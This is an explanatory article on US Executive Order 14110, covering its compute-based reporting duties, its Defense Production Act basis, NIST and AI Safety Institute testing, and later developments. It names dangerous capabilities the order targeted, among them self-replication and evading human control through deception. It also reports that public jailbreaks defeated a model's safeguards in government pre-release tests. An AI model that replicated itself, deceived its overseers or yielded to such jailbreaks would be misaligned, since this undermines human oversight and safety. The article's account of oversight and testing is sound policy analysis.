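# Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI: what it required, and why it came two days before the Bletchley summit

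## What was Executive Order 14110, and what legal power did it rest on?

Executive Order 14110, titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence," was a written instruction on artificial intelligence (AI) that President Joe Biden issued to US government agencies on 30 October 2023. Most of it gave those agencies tasks with deadlines. A short part required developers of the largest AI models to report to the Commerce Department on what they were building, how they protected it and how it had performed in safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a law Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, for that part. He signed the order two days before Britain opened an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

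### Why an executive order

A president can use an executive order to direct how departments spend money and exercise powers they already have, but not to appropriate new money or create a crime. An order can put a duty on a private company only if the Constitution or an act of Congress already gives the president the authority to do so. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, when it struck down President Harry Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills. Any later president can cancel an executive order with a signature.

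When Biden issued the order in 2023, Congress had passed no law on how companies build or release advanced AI models, and even the order's definition of AI came from a 2020 act about coordinating federal research. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to guard unreleased models against theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. The commitments carried no reporting schedule or penalty. The order required companies to report on some of the same subjects, chiefly testing and security. The administration did not regard this as a substitute for legislation. When the reporting began, it was also looking to Congress,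 as Boak (2024) noted in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

### Training compute, model weights and red-teaming

The order's main reporting threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A modern AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers. Developers start with random values, run text or other data through the model, and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. For language models, a common rule of thumb is six operations per number in the model for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion numbers and 2 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24 operations. The threshold was roughly eighty times higher. Compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do, but a developer can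 estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows the model's abilities.

The numbers themselves are the model weights. They matter for security because anyone who copies the file containing them can run the model without the developer's help, and can often retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Red-teaming means testing a system as an adversary would. The order defined it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities," often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. A red team might spend weeks trying to extract instructions for making a pathogen from a model, or test whether it can find and exploit security flaws in software.

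### What the order contained

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register and opens with eight principles. The first six are that AI should be safe and secure, and that policy should promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance civil rights, protect consumers, and preserve privacy. The last two concern the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad.

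Most of the order assigns work to federal agencies. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on how banks should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to produce testing guidelines. The State Department and the US Agency for International Development had a year to write a playbook on AI in global development. To coordinate this work, Biden created a White House AI Council under his deputy chief of staff for policy, with 28 other named officials, including most of the cabinet and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

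The order had limits even within the government. Its definition of "agency" left out the independent regulatory agencies, which Biden only "encouraged" to take part in work on critical infrastructure. The agencies it covered had to act within existing law and available funds, and the closing section gave nobody a right to sue if they failed to comply.

Almost all the provisions aimed at private parties are in section 4.2. The order told the commerce secretary to use the DPA to require reports from developers of the largest models and owners of very large computing clusters. It also told the secretary to propose rules, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for US cloud companies whose foreign customers train large models. The reporting requirement was the binding part of the order for developers, and section 4.2 did not require a license to build or release a model. That limit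 matters a good deal for the legal argument.

### The information power and Commerce's case for using it

The original DPA had seven titles. Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three that remain. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fill them before other orders. Title III lets him finance production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers.

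Biden used Title VII of the Defense Production Act. Section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) allows the president, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," to obtain information from any person, require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, as may be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the act. The section also explicitly covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, which is negligible for a company training models on this scale. An earlier executive order had delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

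Section 705 is broad, but the information has to serve the purposes of the act, and the act concerns defense supply. Commerce therefore needed to explain why a chatbot developer's test results were a matter of defense supply. It did so at length on 11 September 2024, in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), more than seven months after BIS had sent companies a first mandatory survey. The argument runs as follows:

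1. The DPA authorizes the president to keep US industry ready to supply the national defense, and the act links that readiness to the industry's international competitiveness.
2. Manufacturers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already build AI models into their products.
3. Dual-use foundation models, the order's term for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, could improve those products further. Other countries are working to adopt such models for defense, so US defense companies will have to adopt them as well.
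4. The government must be ready to ensure that defense companies can get these models. To decide whether it should stimulate their development, it needs to know who is building them, who plans to, and who has the hardware.
5. Defense companies need models that are reliable and hard to attack. An unpredictable model could cause injury or death, and an enemy might disable or manipulate a poorly protected one. The government therefore needs test results and details of security practices.
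6. Foreign adversaries or non-state groups may use the models to develop weapons. The government needs to know which dangerous capabilities developers have found, so that it can prepare the defense industry to counter them.

Some steps are stronger than others. For the second, Commerce cited mostly company announcements and product pages about things such as AI-piloted aircraft and navigation without GPS. These show that defense companies use AI, but they show much less about large general-purpose models, so the third step rests on what such models "could" do. The fourth and fifth steps resemble an ordinary industrial survey, in which a buyer wants to know who makes a product, how much of it there is and whether it works. The sixth step has the least to do with supply, because a government worried about AI-assisted bioweapons would want those test results even if no defense company bought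 a model.

### Was the act stretched too far?

The main objection to this use of the DPA is that Congress wrote the law to secure goods for war, while Biden used it to supervise a technology that Congress had not chosen to regulate. Companies had to report a model because of its size and potential danger, whether or not the Pentagon wanted to buy it.

Others have made versions of this complaint, though not always about this order. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, attacked the order on the day of its release as a large expansion of federal power over innovation. Grabow (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime tool into a general instrument of economic intervention by broadening the meaning of "national defense." Some members of Congress objected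 when Biden used Title III to subsidize clean energy. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, also finds that the act fits AI awkwardly. But his remark in Lawfare about a statute designed for "steel mills and tank factories" concerns the powers of compulsion in Title I, which he distinguishes from the information-gathering authority that Biden used.

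Asking a company what it has built intrudes far less than ordering it to build something, and section 705 contains no list of permitted industries. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress helped widen the meaning of "national defense" by adding emergency preparedness to the definition and later the protection of critical infrastructure, which section 4.2 of the order also invoked. The statute's wording probably supported most of the government's requests. The demand for test results on bioweapons and self-replication was more open to legal challenge, because Commerce had to present a safety concern as a question of industrial readiness.

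No court appears to have settled the matter before Trump revoked the order.

### The act and AI companies since 2025

The Defense Production Act outlived the order, though most of its powers lapsed in October 2025 before Congress revived them in November. Section 705, the information power, is not among the four provisions that the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists as exempt from expiry. A defense bill then extended the act to 30 September 2026, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the date to 11 December 2026. That latest extension was part of a stopgap spending package that became law in early September, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. A House bill, which the House Financial Services Committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would renew the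 act until 2031. It would confine Title I to declared emergencies, but it would keep the information power, bar its use to collect sensitive personal data, and raise the maximum fine to $100,000.

Meanwhile, the Trump administration considered a much harsher use of the DPA. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Officials threatened to invoke the act and use the software without the company's agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Rozenshtein thought this probably meant Title I. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, protested. Warren said Congress had passed the act to "mobilize the country's economic and industrial resources," not to let officials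 extort companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Opponents of Biden's reporting requirements could have made the same point about the act's purpose. But the episode also strengthens Commerce's 2024 argument, because the Pentagon wanted a general-purpose model badly enough to threaten compulsion.

The government later used other tools. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and, for 18 days in June, reportedly placed export controls on two of its models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. The litigation that followed concerned the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company and did not address the reach of the DPA. A federal judge sided with Anthropic in August, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), while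 an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Trump made government access to new models voluntary. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on 2 June 2026, directed agencies to design a framework through which developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that the order rules out reading those provisions as authority for mandatory licensing.

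### The revocation

The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order. Trump did so through Executive Order 14148, which canceled dozens of Biden's directives. He gave his reasons concerning AI three days later, on 23 January 2025, in a second order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and that the country needed systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas." The new policy was to sustain American dominance in AI. Trump did not argue that Biden had misused the Defense Production Act.

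Revoking Executive Order 14110 did not by itself undo what agencies had done under it. Trump therefore told three advisers, including his special adviser for AI and crypto, to review all rules, policies and other agency actions under the order and identify any that conflicted with the new policy. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as the law allowed, and to grant all available exemptions until they had done so.

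## What did AI developers have to report, and whom did the 10^26 threshold catch?

Section 4.2(a) of Biden's order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require reports from companies that were building one of the largest AI models or intended to build one. These companies had to report on an ongoing basis.

### What went into a report

The list in the Federal Register first required a developer to describe what it was training or planned to train, and how it protected the process, physically and on its networks, against "sophisticated threats." That phrase suggests foreign intelligence services, which might tamper with the training as well as steal the finished model. The developer also had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and how they were protected. The owner and possessor can differ because a company may keep its weights on a cloud provider's servers.

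Developers also had to submit red-team results, with a description of what they had done to improve those results and make the model more secure. NIST was to write guidance for this testing. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on four subjects:

- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them;
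- whether it could use software or tools to influence "real or virtual events";
- whether it could replicate itself or spread.

The third subject is vague but probably covers models that act through other programs, for example by sending messages, moving money or operating machinery. The fourth covers models that copy themselves to other computers and keep running there.

Until NIST issued its guidance, the reporting rule covered only testing that the company "has conducted." A developer that had never checked whether its model could help with bioweapons broke no rule and had nothing to report on the subject. It might even have been better off not checking, because the government would see whatever a thorough red team found. For the period after NIST's guidance, the wording implies that companies would test along NIST's lines but doesn't require them to.

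Section 4.2(a) also did not let officials delay or block a release, whatever the results showed. The White House promised in a fact sheet issued with the order that these measures would ensure AI systems were safe before companies made them public, but the reporting duty could not do that by itself. An official who read an alarming report would have had to persuade the company to hold back, or find another law to use.

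Cluster owners only had to report that they had acquired, built or come to possess a cluster, where it was, and how much computing power it had. This duty applied to individuals and organizations of any kind, including cloud companies that trained no large models of their own. The reports would have shown the government where someone could train such a model.

### The definition and the numerical triggers

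Biden defined a dual-use foundation model mainly by what it could do. It had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data without labels that people have added). It had to contain at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. And it had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

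- substantially helping non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in many targets;
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users away from the dangerous abilities.

This definition is hard to apply before training, and even afterward a developer might honestly disagree with the government about whether its model was dangerous. Biden therefore told the commerce secretary to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the secretary did so, the order set numerical thresholds. The reporting rules covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA or proteins.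 They covered a computing cluster if its machines sat in one data center, were linked at over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

The thresholds did not match the definition well. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, even if no one had found a dangerous ability in it, but did not have to report a dangerous model below that threshold. The biological threshold of 10^23 operations fits the definition least. EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3, released in June 2024, had 98 billion parameters and took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times that threshold. But ESM3 works only with proteins, so it hardly meets the definition's requirement that a model be "applicable across a wide range of contexts."

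In section 4.2(c), which relied on a different law, Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would name the customer and disclose the training run, and foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information. Under the interim test, a model counted only if it both needed more than 10^26 operations and trained on a cluster of threshold size. Commerce published a proposal in January 2024. The rules would put no duty on an American developer training its own model.

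### How much training is 10^26 operations?

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token comes from counting the steps of training. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more. For a model with 500 billion parameters:

- operations per token: 6 × 5 × 10^11 = 3 × 10^12
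- tokens needed to reach the threshold: 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^13, or about 33 trillion

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens of text. The training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the threshold.

A cluster exactly at the reporting limit would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, for such a run at its theoretical maximum speed. No cluster reaches that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilization, the run would take 29 days. The same cluster would pass the biological threshold in 17 minutes at full speed.

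Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip when Biden signed the order, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A cluster at the reporting threshold would therefore have needed about 100,000 of them. The H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so by that measure 50,000 would have been enough, and the order did not specify which precision to use. A company could also cross the 10^26-operation model threshold without owning a reportable cluster, by running 25,000 H100s at 40% utilization for about four months.

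### The survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register. Companies would notify BIS by email every quarter if they were carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a threshold cluster, or planned to within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

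BIS kept the main threshold but changed several of the surrounding conditions:

| Condition | Order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | Over 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20, "without sparsity" |
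| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location of machines | A single data center | No such condition |

The words "without sparsity" excluded the higher speeds that chipmakers sometimes advertise, which a chip reaches only by skipping zeros. Dropping the single-building condition mattered more, because under the order's wording an owner could have stayed below the limit by splitting a cluster between two neighboring data centers. BIS also defined training to include later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. The term "company" could include universities and research centers.

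BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that responding would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. The range of companies is strangely wide for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, though confidentiality may have kept BIS from being more exact.

It is unclear what happened to the proposal after comments closed on 11 October 2024. Three months later, Trump revoked the order that the proposal was meant to carry out, but the government kept its power to collect information under the Defense Production Act. Little is publicly known about how companies answered the January survey. The act bars the government from publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense.

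### Was compute a good thing to measure?

In the same proposal, issued nearly a year after Biden signed the order, BIS wrote that the 10^26 threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use." The threshold was aimed at the next generation of models. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3 above it, which would make Grok 3 one of the first such models, but xAI released it in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. While the order was in force, the reporting duty probably covered mostly plans and hardware.

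The high threshold spared universities and small companies, and it gave the government notice before a new class of model existed. Compute also suits a rule that has to work early, because developers budget for it months in advance. Officials can check the figure against chips, electricity and money, which are all hard to hide at this scale. More compute has also generally produced more capable models. If only dangerous capabilities had triggered the duty to report, each developer would have had to judge its own model, with an interest in finding it harmless.

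Most objections to the threshold concern what happens as training methods improve. If developers learn to get the same ability from a third of the compute, a fixed threshold lets through models that it would once have caught. The count also doesn't reflect how a company uses its operations. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or let a finished model reason for longer before it answers, and gain abilities with little extra training. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers, although it takes less hardware time. Biden anticipated some of this when he told Commerce to keep updating the conditions, but in September 2024 BIS proposed 10^26 again.

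The best evidence on this point came in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, according to a LessWrong thread (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A broader definition of training, such as the one BIS proposed, would therefore not have brought those models over the threshold.

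"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer methods could cut this to about 10^26 for an equally capable model. If these guesses are roughly right, the threshold would still have caught the strongest models in 2026 but missed many just behind them, and it would soon have missed models as strong as Fable 5.0 too.

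This weakens 10^26 as a test for individual models more than as a test for companies. Anthropic would probably still have had to report under Biden's order if it had planned even one training run above 10^26 operations or had a computing cluster large enough to report. BIS proposed asking companies for the red-team results of "any" dual-use foundation model, which it defined by capability, so it might have been able to ask about a company's smaller models once a larger run or a cluster had triggered a notification. But elsewhere in the proposal BIS said the duty applied to models that met the technical conditions, so a company could have disputed such questions.

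A lower threshold would cover more models. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected to a proposed federal cutoff of 10^25 operations. He argued that it would burden smaller developers and favor richer laboratories, and that it was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later undercuts the second argument, since most of 2026's Claude models were within a factor of ten of that cutoff or below it, but it does not address his concern about smaller developers. The European Union's AI Act already uses 10^25, but only as a presumption. A company can argue that its model does not belong in the strictest category, and the European Commission can add a model that used less compute. Biden's interim thresholds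 did not allow such case-by-case adjustments.

AI companies have also begun to discuss measures other than compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss reflects improvements in method that a count of operations does not capture, but it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

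### The number in state law

The 10^26 threshold remained in use after the order ended because state legislatures copied it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, used the same threshold and also required that training cost more than $100 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law and kept the 10^26 threshold. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

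These laws attach different duties to the 10^26 threshold. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how California, New York and Illinois have all legislated on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Biden's order required developers to report confidentially to a federal agency, whereas California and New York make large developers publish their safety frameworks. Both states reserve the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller company that crosses the compute threshold has lighter obligations.

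States that adopted the order's 10^26 threshold have the same problem. If most of 2026's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, they are not frontier models under California's definition, although Anthropic is covered if it has trained a larger one. California's legislature expected the definition to become outdated and told the state's Department of Technology to review it every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The state is also considering going further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the state's November 2026 release as next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

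### Trump's review by capability

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 contains no compute figure. Under the Federal Register text, agencies develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." Developers may ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies for the order's voluntary early review and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get access next.

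Trump had been due to sign a similar draft on 21 May but pulled back because he thought it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

A capability test can catch a model that a compute threshold misses, like the smaller Claude models, and exempt a large model that is poor at hacking. But officials can test a model only once it exists, so they get less warning than from a report on planned training. The measure covers only cyber abilities, while Biden's interim list also included bioweapons and self-replication. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer may not know the threshold unless it asks.

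The administration finalized the voluntary framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had access to the framework, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By then the White House had also announced another executive order, on "super intelligence," and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, at the announcement on 29 September, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

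## What was NIST told to do, and how did the US AI Safety Institute come about?

NIST had not yet written its guidance on red-teaming when Biden signed the order, and Section 4.1 gave it 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to do so. By then it also had to produce companions to two of its frameworks, one for generative AI and one for secure software, and launch an initiative on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. NIST works mainly on measurement and technical standards. It does not regulate AI companies, which are free to ignore its advice.

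### What NIST published

NIST finished both companions on the day of the deadline. The first, NIST AI 600-1, applies the AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. The framework is a voluntary guide from January 2023 that sorts an organization's work on AI risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The companion lists 12 risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, invented facts, leaks of personal data and harmful bias, and suggests just over 200 actions against them. Many are ordinary, such as verifying the sources and citations in a system's answers before release and continuing to do so afterward. NIST sets no limit on how many errors are acceptable, so two companies could follow the same advice and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

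The second, SP 800-218A, extends the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's list of practices for writing software that is hard to attack. An attacker can corrupt an AI model through its training data, so NIST asks developers to check that data for tampering before using it. It also asks them to restrict access to the model's weights. Companies had to report to BIS on similar security subjects, but the order did not require anyone to follow the guide.

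The order required NIST only to launch an initiative on benchmarks, with a focus on harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST started two programs in the spring of 2024. In NIST GenAI, some research teams submit systems that generate content and others submit systems that try to detect it. The other program, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), combines model tests, red-teaming and trials with ordinary users. ARIA's pilot scenarios included meal planning and television spoilers, which have little to do with cybersecurity or biosecurity. The new AI Safety Institute took on the testing of dangerous capabilities.

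The order also gave the commerce secretary 240 days to report on ways to label AI-made content, such as with watermarks, ways to trace and detect it, and ways to prevent models from producing sexual images of children. Guidance for federal agencies on labeling their own content was to follow. The Energy Department had to develop tools for checking whether a model's answers could pose nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats. It was well suited to the nuclear part because its laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons and have the classified knowledge to judge such answers.

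### The red-team guidance

NIST's red-teaming guidelines were the only item in section 4.1 directly linked to the compulsory reports. Although the guidelines were voluntary, once they existed they would have determined which test results counted as "relevant" for those reports.

The guidance never got beyond a draft while the order was in force. The institute published a first version of NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, on 26 July 2024. It asks a developer to:

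- estimate before training what the model might be able to do, by comparing it with existing models;
- decide how much risk of misuse to accept, and protect the weights accordingly;
- measure the risk, using red teams to see whether attackers could get around the safeguards;
- hold back the release until the risk is under control, and watch for misuse afterward.

This is advice on how to run a safety program. It does not prescribe a set of tests or the scores that should cause alarm, so BIS would have had trouble using it to compare companies' results. Industry was still commenting on the "initial public draft" on 9 September, the date of a letter from the software trade association SIIA, *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). The institute issued a second draft on 15 January 2025, with new appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse. Trump revoked the order five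 days later, so its interim list of four subjects for testing probably governed red-team reports for as long as the order was in force.

### An institute the order does not mention

The name "US AI Safety Institute" does not appear in the Federal Register text of the order, though accounts often credit the order with creating the institute. The most similar name in the text is the AI Safety and Security Board, an advisory committee to the Department of Homeland Security.

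Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. In a press release the same day, the Department of Commerce (2023) said that NIST would lead the institute, which would "support the responsibilities assigned to the Department of Commerce" under the order. The institute would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-made content, provide test environments for researchers, and work with similar bodies abroad, including Britain's.

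The order did not create the institute, though it is easy to think it did. Commerce described the institute as established at Biden's direction, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had helped write the order. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* quotes her as saying that the "first priority" would be NIST's tasks under the order. Because the order had not created the institute, revoking it in 2025 did not abolish the institute.

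### Compulsory reports, voluntary tests

The institute lacked BIS's power to demand information, and it could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. But it could run tests itself, while BIS received companies' own accounts of their tests. A company that refused to let the institute test its model would still have had to report to BIS. Neither body could stop a release.

Both channels were in use by the order's first anniversary. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) records that companies had notified the department of red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters, and that the institute had completed its first test of a model before release. Biden had just issued a national security memorandum that made the institute the center of the government's testing of advanced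 models, but the institute still needed the companies' cooperation to test models before release.

### Staff, consortium and agreements

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named the institute's leaders in February 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, was a lawyer and White House economic adviser. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, had led the development of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety in April. He was a former OpenAI researcher who had helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute that year, much less than the cost of training a leading model.

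In May, as a second international summit opened in Seoul, Raimondo released a strategy for the institute. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists the problems the institute hoped to address, including the lack of standard metrics for advanced AI and underdeveloped testing methods. The institute had also opened an office in the San Francisco Bay Area, partly to recruit.

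The US AI Safety Institute's consortium began in February 2024 with more than 200 members and had about 280 by October. AI developers, universities and civil society groups joined working groups on subjects such as red-teaming and capability tests. Companies that joined did not have to hand over their models.

The institute needed separate agreements for that, and it announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute would suggest safety improvements and do research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks. As announced, the agreements did not commit either company to delay a release if the institute found something worrying.

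### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first model tested under these agreements was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on 22 October 2024. The American and British institutes tested it before its release and published their findings on 19 November. The tests covered biology, cyber operations, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. The institutes compared it with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o.

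In the American cyber test, the model attempted 40 public "capture the flag" problems, in which a player exploits a security flaw to find hidden text. It solved about a third, roughly as many as the best comparison model. In another test, it had to improve the speed or quality of a machine-learning model, scored from 0% for no improvement to 100% for the best human result. It averaged 57%, against 48% for the best comparison model.

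American testers tried to get past the model's safeguards with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that were already public, and in most cases the model gave answers it should have withheld. The institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other systems.

The institutes had limited time and called their findings preliminary. They did not judge whether the model was safe to release, and they published the results four weeks after Anthropic had released it. The exercise did show that a government body could test a commercial model before its release and publish unflattering results. It also gave the institutes a baseline for their test of OpenAI's o1 that December, when o1 solved 45% of the same 40 cyber problems.

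### From safety institute to CAISSI

Kelly left in February 2025. That June, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security." The renamed center continued testing by agreement.

Trump wants Americans to call AI "super intelligence," or SI (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

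The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is narrower than the 2023 plan in some ways and broader in others. The center is industry's main government contact for testing and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors in adversaries' systems, tracks international competition, and is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The 2023 announcement contained nothing like that last task. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a March presentation, lists the adoption of American AI at home and competition with China among the focus areas.

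Much of the center's work would still have fit the old institute's role. In 2026 it made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives. The center also assessed two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

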